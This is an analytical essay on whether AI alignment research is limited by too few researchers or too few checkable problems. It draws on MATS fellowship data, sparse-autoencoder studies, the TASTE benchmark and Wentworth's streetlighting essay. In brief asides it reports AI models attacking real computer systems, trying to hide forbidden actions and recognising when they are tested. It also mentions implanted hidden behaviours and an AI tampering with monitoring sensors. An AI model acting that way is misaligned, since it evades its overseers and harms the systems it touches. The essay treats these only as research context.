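Acceptance at a good conference means several reviewers found the work sound and interesting, usually without rerunning the experiments. MATS credits its summer 2024 cohort with papers at workshops of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and with contributions to a paper on AI debate that won a best-paper award at ICML 2024. ICML met in July 2024, soon after the cohort began, and reviewing takes months, so any fellows who worked on the winning paper must have done so before the summer programme.

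Replication is stronger evidence, especially when the second team uses different models and data. Use in a deployed system is usually the strongest, because a company that relies on a method has reason to notice when it fails. This is less true for the problems that are hardest to check. A company could use a faulty detector of hidden goals for years without noticing, because any goal it missed would stay hidden.

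### How sparse autoencoders rose and fell

Sparse autoencoders are a method for finding readable features inside a model, and their history shows how much these measures can differ. When a language model processes text, each of its artificial neurons takes on a numerical value called an activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, though researchers had hoped each would stand for one concept. One hypothesis, superposition, is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 might mean "chair", and 2 and 3 might mean "bread".

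A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these combinations. It converts the model's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the few that are not. Training minimises:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

The reconstruction error measures how much information the conversion lost. The other term penalizes the network for using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. If the method works, a person can tell what concept a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

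In September 2023, the MATS fellow Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors applied sparse autoencoders to language models. The features they found were rated easier to interpret than those from other methods, using an automated scoring procedure. The team also studied how a model predicts which person a sentence will mention next, and pinpointed the features responsible more precisely than earlier methods could. Anthropic published similar results a few weeks later, so the method would probably have spread without the fellowship.

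The 2023 work on sparse autoencoders spread quickly. In 2025 Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that autoencoders had been the hot topic in their branch of interpretability for a year and a half. Judged by citations, the 2023 work was a success. But nobody had a list of the true concepts inside a model to compare with the features the autoencoders found. Most studies judged autoencoders by reconstruction error and similar scores, which are easy to compute.

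In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on probing, a practical task in which a simple classifier uses a model's activations to answer a question about the text. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They then made the task harder in ways they expected to favour autoencoders, such as supplying very few examples or mislabelling some of them. For each dataset they chose the best of several standard classifiers, then chose again with autoencoder-based classifiers added to the options. Adding these classifiers brought no consistent improvement.

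Several promising results disappeared when the team made the comparison fairer. In one test, letting the autoencoder classifiers combine information from a whole text raised the share of datasets on which they won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when a standard classifier could do the same. Newer autoencoders had better reconstruction scores but were not significantly better at probing.

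At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe, which uses a single direction in the model's activations, was nearly perfect even on jailbreaks absent from its training data. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A classifier that used about 20 features could fit it, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

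The autoencoders helped the DeepMind team find flaws in its data, such as harmful and harmless prompts that differed in punctuation. But the team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

The two negative results are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both teams relied mainly on autoencoders that DeepMind had released for its Gemma models. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a Llama model, and Smith and colleagues cite negative results from other groups on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. Taken together, these results are better supported than most alignment findings.

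Both companies later changed their priorities. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and six colleagues, including Engels, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how the DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress empirically. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted away from fully explaining how models work, towards research likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months.

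Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence against autoencoders than DeepMind's experiments, because some of the reasons for it could have led a team to change direction even if its old methods were working. Lindsey did say that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but also gave two other reasons. Models have begun to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. The company has also had to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

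Simpler tools have reached practical use. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used a linear probe to check whether its Claude Mythos model recognised that it was being tested, and found that it did in 8% to 17% of cases. Lindsey reports that Anthropic also runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

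### A question answered or effort misspent

One can see this as research working as it should. In 2023 nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would be useful. Within about a year and a half, researchers had devised a demanding test and published an answer they did not want. A MATS fellow was first author of the early paper, and Engels, also a fellow, was joint first author of the critical one, so the fellowship provided labor for both the method and its test. If the test would have come later without the extra researchers, they sped up progress by making a vague question checkable.

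The same history also looks like streetlighting. For much of that time, researchers worked to improve reconstruction scores because they could measure them, but the improvements did not carry over to practical tasks. Smith and colleagues recommend doing much less of this work in future.

The probing test may have a similar weakness. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* argued that even a perfect autoencoder could lose the comparison, because probing starts from a known concept and autoencoders are mainly meant to discover unknown ones. Someone replied that the results do matter little to anyone who wants autoencoders only for discovery, but that autoencoders had still become much less promising for practical work.

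AuditBench, a set of 56 models with deliberately implanted hidden behaviours, comes closer to testing discovery. MATS lists two of the paper's 11 authors as fellows. The researchers gave an AI investigator various tools and measured how often it found the hidden behaviour. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only query the model from outside. Hidden behaviours that arise naturally could be harder or easier to find than these implanted ones.

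The timing counts against a simple version of the checkability explanation. Probing was already a standard technique in 2023, so researchers could have run a smaller version of the comparison well before 2025, although DeepMind's later release of autoencoders made a thorough one much easier. A useful, checkable problem was available, but few people worked on it while a popular method attracted attention and money. Nor does this show a shortage of researchers, since many were working on autoencoders. Their choice of problems seems to have been the larger difficulty.

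Researchers still disagree about whether autoencoders were solving the right problem. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of one large model, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main function. If that holds up, many neurons were readable without an autoencoder. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the work, which ranged from an OpenAI employee calling it possibly a major moment in scientific history to interpretability researchers calling it fine. Mowshowitz considered it important but overstated.

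A history like this is also hard to turn into a count of validated results. Suppose the number of researchers in a subfield doubles, confirmed successes stay at four a year, and confirmed failures rise from two to six. Counting only successes gives an output elasticity of 0. Counting both gives ln(10/6) / ln(2), or 0.74. There is a good case for counting confirmed failures, because they can stop people from wasting effort. But a subfield could then appear productive by repeatedly ruling out methods few people had believed in.

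### How well researchers agree about quality

Where there is no clear test, someone has to judge the quality of the work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured the consistency of experienced researchers' judgements in *TASTE*, as part of a project to find out whether AI models can also judge research quality. Hasan Baig was a fellow in Anthropic's programme.

The team used an AI model to write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. It recruited ten researchers from MATS and Constellation with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

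Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussion and 49% of the time afterwards, where chance would give 50%. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that a researcher had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about. Those made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

Low agreement does not have to mean that the judges are useless. If one proposal really is better, and two people judge independently with the same probability p of being right, then:

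agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, 53% agreement corresponds to each judge being right about 62% of the time, and the majority view of five such judges would be right about 72% of the time. But if the judges share a mistaken belief, they can agree often and still be wrong.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, because one proposal was in 40 of the 166 eligible pairs. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. For 50 of these pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%. The pairs were chosen for clear judgments, so agreement on typical proposals is probably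 much lower.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Recordings of the discussions partly support this objection. About 37% of disagreements came from misreading, unclear text, uncertainty about the question or ignorance of earlier work, all of which more time could reduce. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and experiments could settle some of those. A further 21% came from how researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success, and these disagreements might remain even after an experiment was finished.

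AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences in 60% of the pairs, and the other models were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, so it must have matched the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18. The models did worse partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to.

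Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score is about 5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Models do much better when experiments produce a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave them eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. A separate AI agent wrote the code, so programming skill mattered less. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same result. The contrast with TASTE fits the view that progress is faster on checkable problems. But the two benchmarks test different skills, and disagreement among the human judges limits how high any model can score on TASTE.

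### What publication data can settle

The growth in publications fits both explanations. About three quarters of the fellows in cohorts 6 and 7 have published, which rules out the extreme possibility that newcomers had run out of publishable projects by 2025. The share of papers that become validated results would be more informative, but nobody, including MATS, has published it.

Someone could estimate the validated share by taking papers from before and after the influx and checking whether each one's results had been validated two years after publication. In the earlier example of a subfield with 60 checkable problems, the share fell from 50% to 30%. Detecting a fall that large four times out of five would take about 90 papers from each period if everyone agreed on which results counted as validated.

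Mistakes in judging the papers would make the fall look smaller. The study would need about 175 papers from each period if judges were right 87% of the time, as an agreement rate of 77% would imply, but about 1,600 if they were right 62% of the time. That is far more than all MATS alumni have published. Counting cases in which an unrelated team used a fellow's method or test would be more practical, since people can usually agree on whether that happened. This count would miss good work that nobody had used yet, which is probably more common in subfields where checking is hard.

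## Which subfields the new researchers entered

The checkability explanation predicts that newcomers will crowd into subfields where people can confirm results, while the labor explanation does not. Fellows' project topics can help test this prediction, but only if someone measures each subfield's checkability independently of where the newcomers went.

### Measuring checkability separately from popularity

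A fair test starts with a list of subfields and written rules for sorting projects into them, both settled before anyone starts counting. Two people then sort the projects independently, using descriptions that leave out the cohort and the mentor's name.

The rules matter because many projects fit more than one subfield. One of the 137 projects SPAR offered for spring 2026 searches a model's internals for signs of deception and power-seeking in order to stop harmful actions. SPAR labels it as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Counting it fully under each label would give it three times the weight of a project with one label, so it should count as a third of a project in each subfield. Another project, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, is outside alignment research and should not be counted.

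The two sorters may agree often just because most projects belong to one subfield. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two sorters agree on 80% of projects and would have agreed on 30% by chance, kappa is 0.71. If they would have agreed on 70% by chance, kappa is only 0.33, and each subfield's share of projects would depend heavily on who did the sorting.

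Other people should score how easily each subfield's results can be checked. A better test than a rating would give several judges real claimed results from each subfield, some with known errors, and record how often they reach the right verdict and how many hours they take. Asking them to rate interpretability from 0 to 10 would mostly measure its reputation. The judges should not know how many fellows each subfield attracted. Alignment researchers already have a good idea of those numbers, so judges from neighbouring areas of machine learning would be safer, though they would need more time.

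With scores between 0 and 1, one can then calculate how far newcomers lean towards checkable subfields:

tilt = sum over subfields of (newcomers' share − incumbents' share) × checkability

Suppose evaluations score 0.8 for checkability, interpretability 0.5 and theory 0.2. Of the newcomers, 50% enter evaluations, 30% interpretability and 20% theory, while the incumbents' shares before the influx were 30%, 30% and 40%. Multiplying each difference in share by the subfield's score and adding the results gives a tilt of 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. A positive tilt fits the checkability explanation, although deadlines and funders can also cause one. A tilt of zero counts against the explanation only if incumbents were not already concentrated in the more checkable subfields.

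### How late scoring makes the argument circular

No one appears to have published such scores, so people usually judge how checkable a subfield is after they know whether it became popular. The checkability explanation can then fit almost any outcome.

Interpretability, for example, could be scored high or low on how easily its results can be checked. Sparse autoencoders had precise reconstruction scores, but there was no list of true concepts to check their features against. Someone who knows that interpretability attracted many fellows can point to the reconstruction scores and conclude that newcomers crowded into a checkable subfield, but could have pointed to the missing list if the fellows had stayed away.

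Careful judges can also go wrong if they score subfields too late. Suppose two subfields both deserved a checkability score of 0.5 in 2021, and 80 of 100 newcomers joined one of them because a well-known mentor worked there. Over the next few years, those newcomers built benchmarks that raised its score to 0.8. A judge who scored both subfields in 2026 would find 80% of the newcomers in the more checkable one, even though checkability had nothing to do with their choice. Judges should therefore score results and methods from before the influx.

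The list of subfields can introduce a similar bias. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a large catalogue of research agendas, tries to include early work that is hard to describe, but acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that could already become a paper. A study that took its subfields from such a catalogue would miss many of the subfields whose work is hardest to check.

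### What fellows worked on

MATS published figures for two early cohorts. In the summer 2023 cohort, about a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. A demonstration produces a dangerous behaviour under controlled conditions to show that it is possible. Some of the cohort worked on less popular subjects, such as agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals) and cooperation between AI systems.

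The following winter, 52% of presentations featured interpretability, according to MATS. Part of the increase may come from a looser definition, since a presentation can feature interpretability without being mainly about mechanistic interpretability. Someone who had criticised MATS's priorities at the time later estimated the share of mechanistic interpretability at between a third and a half.

The change is also less certain than it would seem from the number of fellows, because fellows with the same mentor usually work on related subjects. If the 60 summer fellows and 63 winter fellows had all chosen their subjects independently, a rise from 20% to 52% would be about four standard errors. If each mentor's group counts as a single choice, there are 15 choices in the summer and 23 in the winter, and the rise is a little over two standard errors. Neel Nanda's interpretability stream had 10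 of the winter fellows. Without them, and assuming one presentation per fellow, interpretability's winter share would have been about 43%.

MATS then decided to reduce interpretability's dominance, support governance mentors and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. The critic thought MATS moved away from interpretability afterwards. Any fall in interpretability's share would result from MATS's decision, so it would not show that the subfield had run short of checkable problems.

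The latest data covering several programmes come from Garg's December 2026 survey of projects at MATS, SPAR and two other fellowships. Garg wanted to find out which research areas the field was choosing for new researchers, so the survey measures what projects mentors offered, before applicants accepted or declined them.

The combined shares count a SPAR project and a MATS stream as one entry each, although a stream may take several fellows for months of full-time work, while people can join SPAR projects remotely. With 137 projects in one round, SPAR could strongly influence the shares even if MATS supplied more research time. Weighting each entry by the number of people and the hours they work would give a better estimate of where new labour went. A single year of data also cannot show a trend, but applying Garg's labels to the programmes' older lists would show whether the spread across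 subfields had changed as the fellowships grew.

### Applicants, mentors and funders

A fellow's subject depends on what the fellow wants, what mentors offer and what funders will pay for. Applications to MATS's summer 2026 cohort give some evidence of what applicants want. The table uses figures from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Applicants could select several tracks and selected 1.6 on average, so the rows overlap. An applicant counts as ranked if at least one stream considered them good enough for an offer or the waitlist.

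| Track selected | Applied | Ranked | Offered a place | Offers per application | Offers per ranked applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% | 73% |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% | 48% |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% | 57% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% | 80% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% | 43% |

Most applicants were already interested in experiments when they applied. 76% chose Empirical and 31% chose Theory. Among those who received offers, the shares were 85% and 29%, so admissions changed the mix only moderately. But applicants may have chosen Empirical because they expected MATS to have more places there.

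Judging by track alone, applicants also don't seem to have been much more drawn to empirical work than the people already in the field. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* gives a rough estimate that over 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work.

A research track is a poor guide to how easily its work can be checked, though. MATS's *Stream overview* uses the same "Empirical" label for streams on very different problems. Measuring deception on a fixed test and searching for hidden goals are both empirical, but only the first is easy to check. In theory, mathematicians can check a proof, but it may be much harder to tell whether its assumptions hold for real AI systems.

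The figures are more useful for judging whether theory lacked applicants or places. If too few people had wanted to do theory, mentors would have had to compete for them, and theory applicants would have been more likely than empirical ones to get an offer. If theory had had far too few places, its applicants would have been much less likely to get one. The two rates, 5.2% and 6.4%, are close enough that neither shortage looks severe.

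The rankings suggest that places were the tighter limit. Streams ranked 10.9% of the applicants who selected Theory, compared with 8.7% of those who selected Empirical. But only 48% of the ranked applicants who had selected Theory received offers, compared with 79% of those who had not selected it. That gap is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Applicants who selected Theory received 29% of the offers but made up 62% of the waitlist.

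The gap may also have other causes. Theory mentors may have ranked more people for each place, or the ranking may have come from a stream in another track. At least 17 of the 36 theory applicants with offers had also selected Empirical, so some of them probably went to empirical streams. MATS could settle this by publishing the number of places, ranked applicants and offers for each stream.

If theory was short of places, the small number of theory fellows is weak evidence that theory lacks good problems. It may only mean that few theorists offered to mentor or that MATS chose few of those who did. But a shortage of checkable problems could be an indirect cause, since theorists who cannot show results may struggle to become established enough to mentor.

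MATS also gained more influence over which subjects were available. In summer 2023 it accepted 15 mentors and turned away only about two others who offered, so the subjects largely reflected who volunteered. By winter 2024-25, mentors asked for nearly three times as many fellows as MATS expected to accept, so it had to be much more selective among them.

Good applicants can also be scarce in particular streams. In summer 2023, one mentor accepted nobody because no application met their standards. The following winter, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Breaking these rates down by subfield would help identify where more applicants would have made a difference.

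Funders influence the subjects less directly. MATS said the number of fellows it could support depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for that cohort's mentors. Kidd had already said that funders' preferences affected the choice of mentors for summer 2023, and that MATS wanted more funders so it could support more speculative research. A subject that funders dislike could therefore have few fellows even if it had willing mentors, able applicants and many checkable problems.

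Not all funders favour the same work. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who described advising the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants, continued to value agent foundations and other research outside the main approaches. Mowshowitz suggested that the best projects with easily seen merits probably already have funding, and encouraged donors to support good work that others would find hard to judge. On this view, pressure to keep explaining their work to funders distorts what researchers do.

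### Wentworth's argument about streetlighting

Wentworth claimed in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that most of the field works on easy problems that are unlikely to determine whether humanity survives. He mostly assumed this, linking to other posts for the case against particular agendas, and focused on explaining how the field got that way.

His main explanation is that some researchers are more likely to stay than others. Alice and Bob, the newcomers in the example Kidd quoted, come from this essay. Alice leaves her problem when she gets nowhere, but she might have carried on until she burned out or funders noticed that she had produced nothing. Bob has small results to show, so he continues and funders keep paying him. It is hard to measure how much Bob's work reduces the danger from AI, but easy to see that he is making progress on something.

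This effect can be strong even if nobody prefers easy problems or switches to them. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between easy and hard problems, and each year 80% of those on easy problems stay, compared with 20% of those on hard problems. After two years, 32 people remain on easy problems and 2 on hard ones, so 94% of the remaining group works on easy problems.

Testing Wentworth's explanation requires following the same people for several years. A survey of fellows' projects could completely miss the selection he describes, because the new cohort would still be evenly divided. He also noted that this selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

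Wentworth thought newcomers also avoid hard problems for psychological reasons. In his example, Carol studies how to elicit latent knowledge and realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. Some failures would then be undetectable, so nobody could learn from them or check a solution. She briefly wonders how to do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and returns to an easier problem. Afterwards she justifies this, for example by reasoning that the easier version is a useful step, or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

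He saw a related kind of selection in AI companies. A chief executive who wants to build human-level AI first and also needs a safety strategy is likely to adopt the views of a safety researcher whose ideas seem compatible with racing ahead. The company then has a reason to fund research based on those views, whether or not they are correct.

Wentworth blamed much of the problem on recruitment. He thought many of the newcomers had come through effective altruism student clubs, and that most were ordinary science and engineering undergraduates without enough technical knowledge to make progress on the hardest problems. He wanted people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree, and thought they should form a community mostly separate from the existing field. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* explained that broad technical knowledge helps people notice analogies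 with other subjects and borrow their tools.

This part of the argument is closer to the labor explanation than the complaint about streetlighting suggests. If suitably trained people can make progress on hard problems, then those subfields lack a particular kind of researcher. A small number of physicists could help a lot where many more fellows with ordinary training would add little. Wentworth's evidence was mainly his experience, including a theory conference called ILIAD where many participants saw ways to approach the hard problems. But people who see no way forward are less likely to attend such a conference, and an approach is still far from a confirmed result.

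### Whether MATS moved towards easier problems

Critics have similarly complained that MATS replaced mentors who worked on hard problems with mentors who work on easier ones. In a discussion of MATS's recruitment, one commenter recalled six mentors in about the third cohort who worked on agent foundations or something close to it, including Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. A more recent cohort had more mentors overall, five of them in a group on "Agency". The commenter thought only two of those five studied what agency is. Of the other three, two worked on AI agents as products and one worked mostly on AI consciousness and welfare.

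The mentor lists for summer 2023 and winter 2023-24 show a less consistent change. Nine of the 15 summer mentors did not return that winter. They included Wentworth and Vivek Hebbar, another of the six, but also Ethan Perez and Owain Evans, who are known for experimental work. Kosoy, a theorist, returned after missing the summer, and David Dalrymple, who works on mathematically provable safety, joined for the first time. A longer decline could still have followed.

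If theorists kept applying to mentor and MATS turned them down, a decline would reflect MATS's judgement. If they stopped applying, perhaps because they had lost confidence in their own agendas, it would be better evidence for a shortage of checkable problems. Another participant in the discussion said that mentors increasingly want to do empirical research, and that MATS influences what fellows work on mainly through its choice of mentors.

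### Replies to the charge of streetlighting

A similar dispute had begun after the summer 2023 cohort. A commenter worried that MATS was favouring projects with quick, clear feedback over more speculative and neglected ones, and guessed that without this bias, the shares for evaluations and interpretability might have been half as large or less. Kidd replied that projects which frequently "touch reality" often have the highest expected value. He supported speculative work mainly because it might lead to a new approach and protected the programme against being wrong.

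Kidd's reply defends working on checkable problems more than it denies that MATS favours them. The defence is reasonable, since experiments can expose a mistake that a theorist might not notice for years. But if feedback makes those projects more valuable, a shortage of reliable feedback elsewhere does limit progress, as the checkability explanation holds.

Kidd also said that MATS was then mainly a programme for prosaic alignment, which means aligning systems built with roughly today's methods. Most of its projects should therefore be of that kind, so the cohort is not a good sample of what newcomers would freely choose. Kidd's description does not explain why the programme moved away from its original purpose of bringing people into alignment theory, though the arrival of better AI models to study may be one reason.

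Later reviews of Wentworth's essay were mixed. One reviewer argued that much of what he called streetlighting was correct prioritization by tractability, or how likely a researcher is to make progress. For example, if one problem matters ten times as much as another but progress on it is one-twentieth as likely, working on it is worth half as much. This assumes that the easier work reduces the danger at all, which Wentworth doubts for most of the field.

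The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, 28% of fellows had a doctorate or were studying for one, and 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college. The cohort was therefore more qualified than a typical student club, but these figures don't show that many fellows had the breadth of knowledge Wentworth wanted. Another reviewer found his account of streetlighting and recruitment insightful, but thought that people could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

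Some of the disputed work has proved useful, including Anthropic's linear probes and the fellows' experiments on subliminal learning. Sparse autoencoders have a less encouraging record. One of ILIAD's organisers called them exciting when objecting to Wentworth's dismissal of mainstream research, the year before the two negative results appeared. Work on easy problems therefore seems to have produced both useful tools and wasted effort, but nobody has measured how much of each.

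Several people thought the field had too little theory, even if its experiments were valuable. One argued that theory was far more neglected, so an additional researcher would do more good there. Another thought the field in 2024 would eventually solve the hard problems by working through easier ones, but too slowly, since powerful AI might arrive first. On this view researchers would still create checkable problems, but later, so the disagreement is mainly about speed.

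Others doubted that researchers avoid hard problems at all. One commenter estimated that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem, though they were less confident about researchers they did not know. The commenter argued that if those agendas had fatal flaws, Wentworth should be able to convince the people working on them. Someone replied that researchers often accept that their work is insufficient but still consider it a useful part of a larger solution. If the checkability explanation is right, such arguments should go unresolved, because neither side can test whether the larger solution will work.

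### What future changes would favour each explanation

MATS's plan to run three cohorts a year will make crowding easier to study. If a shortage of researchers limits alignment research, newcomers should spread into subfields where results are hard to check as the checkable ones become crowded, and validated results should follow. If the limit is a shortage of checkable problems, later cohorts should produce more variations on existing projects, which would contradict Kidd's claim that existing agendas can absorb many more people.

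Newcomers can enter a subfield only if mentors and funders offer places in it, so a count of projects doesn't by itself show which subfields they prefer. MATS already asks applicants to rank streams, and it could publish those rankings by subfield to give a better picture of their preferences. If applicants ranked streams whose results are hard to check highly but few places existed, the limit would be mentors or money. If they avoided those streams even when places were available, the difficulty of checking results would be a more likely reason, although concern about future jobs could have the same effect.

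The same rankings could show how applicants respond to a new benchmark. Suppose a subfield gained a credible one between two cohorts while its mentors and funding stayed the same. The checkability explanation predicts that more applicants would rank its streams highly in the next cohort, while the labor explanation predicts little change. Fashion could also draw applicants to a new benchmark, so it would matter whether they kept coming after the first year.

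Established researchers may react differently from newcomers. If labor was scarce, fellows could take over routine experiments and let incumbents move to harder problems. If checkable problems were scarce, incumbents should stay where they can confirm results, or move towards clearer tests. Judging these moves requires the same checkability scores from before the influx, because it would be easy to assume afterwards that incumbents had moved to harder problems. Leaving a crowded subfield would also prove little, since American mathematicians did that after Soviet mathematicians arrived.

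Smith, Nanda and colleagues described the best-documented move so far, in which the Google DeepMind interpretability team turned to practical problems with clearer tests. Short fellowship deadlines or the need for another grant cannot explain this choice, because these researchers had jobs at a large company. The move fits the checkability explanation, but it is only one team's choice, and the team had other reasons for it. The team was disappointed with its earlier methods and believed that the new problems mattered more directly for making advanced AI go well.

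There is little sign that fellows quickly freed their mentors to work on harder problems. In MATS's winter 2023-24 survey, 74% of mentors who responded said that mentoring took time from the same projects they were pursuing outside the programme. The other 26% would have spent some of that time on projects they had no time for during MATS. Any such benefit would probably come later, once former fellows could run routine experiments without much supervision.

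## Where alumni went afterwards

Alumni's later jobs indicate whether the researchers added by fellowships stayed in alignment research, and what work employers and funders will pay for once mentors no longer choose the projects. The labor and checkability explanations predict different outcomes for six parts of a career.

| Career fact | If researchers are scarce | If checkable problems are scarce |
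|---|---|---|
| Time to a research post | Short in every subfield | Short for alumni with confirmed results, long for those on hard-to-check problems |
| Pay | Rises in every subfield | Rises where results are easy to show and lags elsewhere |
| Repeat fellowships | Rare, because employers hire people after one | Common among alumni with little to show for the first |
| Change of subfield | In all directions, following vacancies | Mostly towards checkable subfields |
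| Moves to capabilities work (making AI systems more powerful) | Few, because alignment employers compete for the same people | More, because progress there is easy to measure |
| Exit from research | Low everywhere | Concentrated in hard-to-check subfields |

Most of the predictions in the right-hand column compare subfields, but programmes have mostly published totals.

### The first months after a fellowship

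The review of MATS's spring 2024 extension gives the most detailed evidence on how quickly alumni find work. About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 fellows. Eleven worked full-time on AI safety, four did some safety-related work, and three had no job. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, and four were in doctoral programmes.

Almost everyone who answered a survey at the end of the extension wanted to join an existing safety organisation, as a first or second choice. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did so, though one person did join a lab in a technical job outside safety. Independent research was therefore probably a fallback for some, and most of those considering it worried about how stable it would be.

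This fits poorly with a simple version of the labor explanation, since employers short of researchers should have hired more of these people quickly. It doesn't support the checkability explanation either, because MATS did not report employment by subfield. The sample is also small, and 18 fellows didn't reply. Depending on what they were doing, the share in full-time safety work could have been anywhere from 31% to 81%.

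By January 2026, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, was doubling, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution. Hiring managers had told MATS that they had money and a clear need to hire, but that applicants fell below their standard. Kidd thought the standard was high because fast-growing teams need people who can soon manage others. He recalled one person on the Anthropic team with 18 direct reports. Employers can therefore be short of researchers while people who have retrained for alignment still can't find work.

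Pay should rise if employers compete for scarce researchers, but most of the public figures are stipends, which depend on sponsors' budgets as well as competition. Anthropic offered its safety fellows $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* offers $8,400 a month, and MATS offered $7,680 a month for extensions in 2026. Anthropic also advertised $3,850 a week for fellows in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good behaviour and is widely used to make them more capable. If safety researchers were much scarcer than other machine-learning researchers, one might expect Anthropic to offer them more, although a company may prefer a single rate for simplicity.

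### Alumni who took another fellowship

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compiled profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal, and found that 72 of them (11.1%) had done another fellowship afterwards. The rate was 6.9% for the 218 people from MATS and 20.2% for the 84 from ERA. That gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

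The most likely reason is that people use ERA as an earlier step than MATS. Only 9.5% of its fellows had done another fellowship before, compared with 15.1% at MATS. It could also be partly because employers regard the two programmes differently.

Clay thought an overall rate of repeat fellowships above 10% didn't seem very efficient. But someone who does a second fellowship may simply have needed six months of support to change careers instead of three. The true rate is probably somewhat higher than 11.1%, because the dataset includes current fellows, who have not had time to start another programme.

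A low rate of repeat fellowships is only weak evidence for the labor explanation, because alumni who can't find a job may instead work independently or leave the field. Programmes can also count another fellowship as a success. Pivotal, for example, lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places where its alumni have gone on to work.

### How many stayed in the field

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and 29% were doing independent alignment research. Together that makes 78%, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. The true retention rate is:

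retention = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × (share of non-respondents who stayed)

| What happened to non-respondents | Retention among all alumni |
|---|---|
| None stayed | 36% |
| They stayed at half the respondents' rate | 57% |
| They stayed at the respondents' rate | 78% |
| All stayed | 90% |

Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't distinguish a field that kept most of its newcomers from one that lost nearly half.

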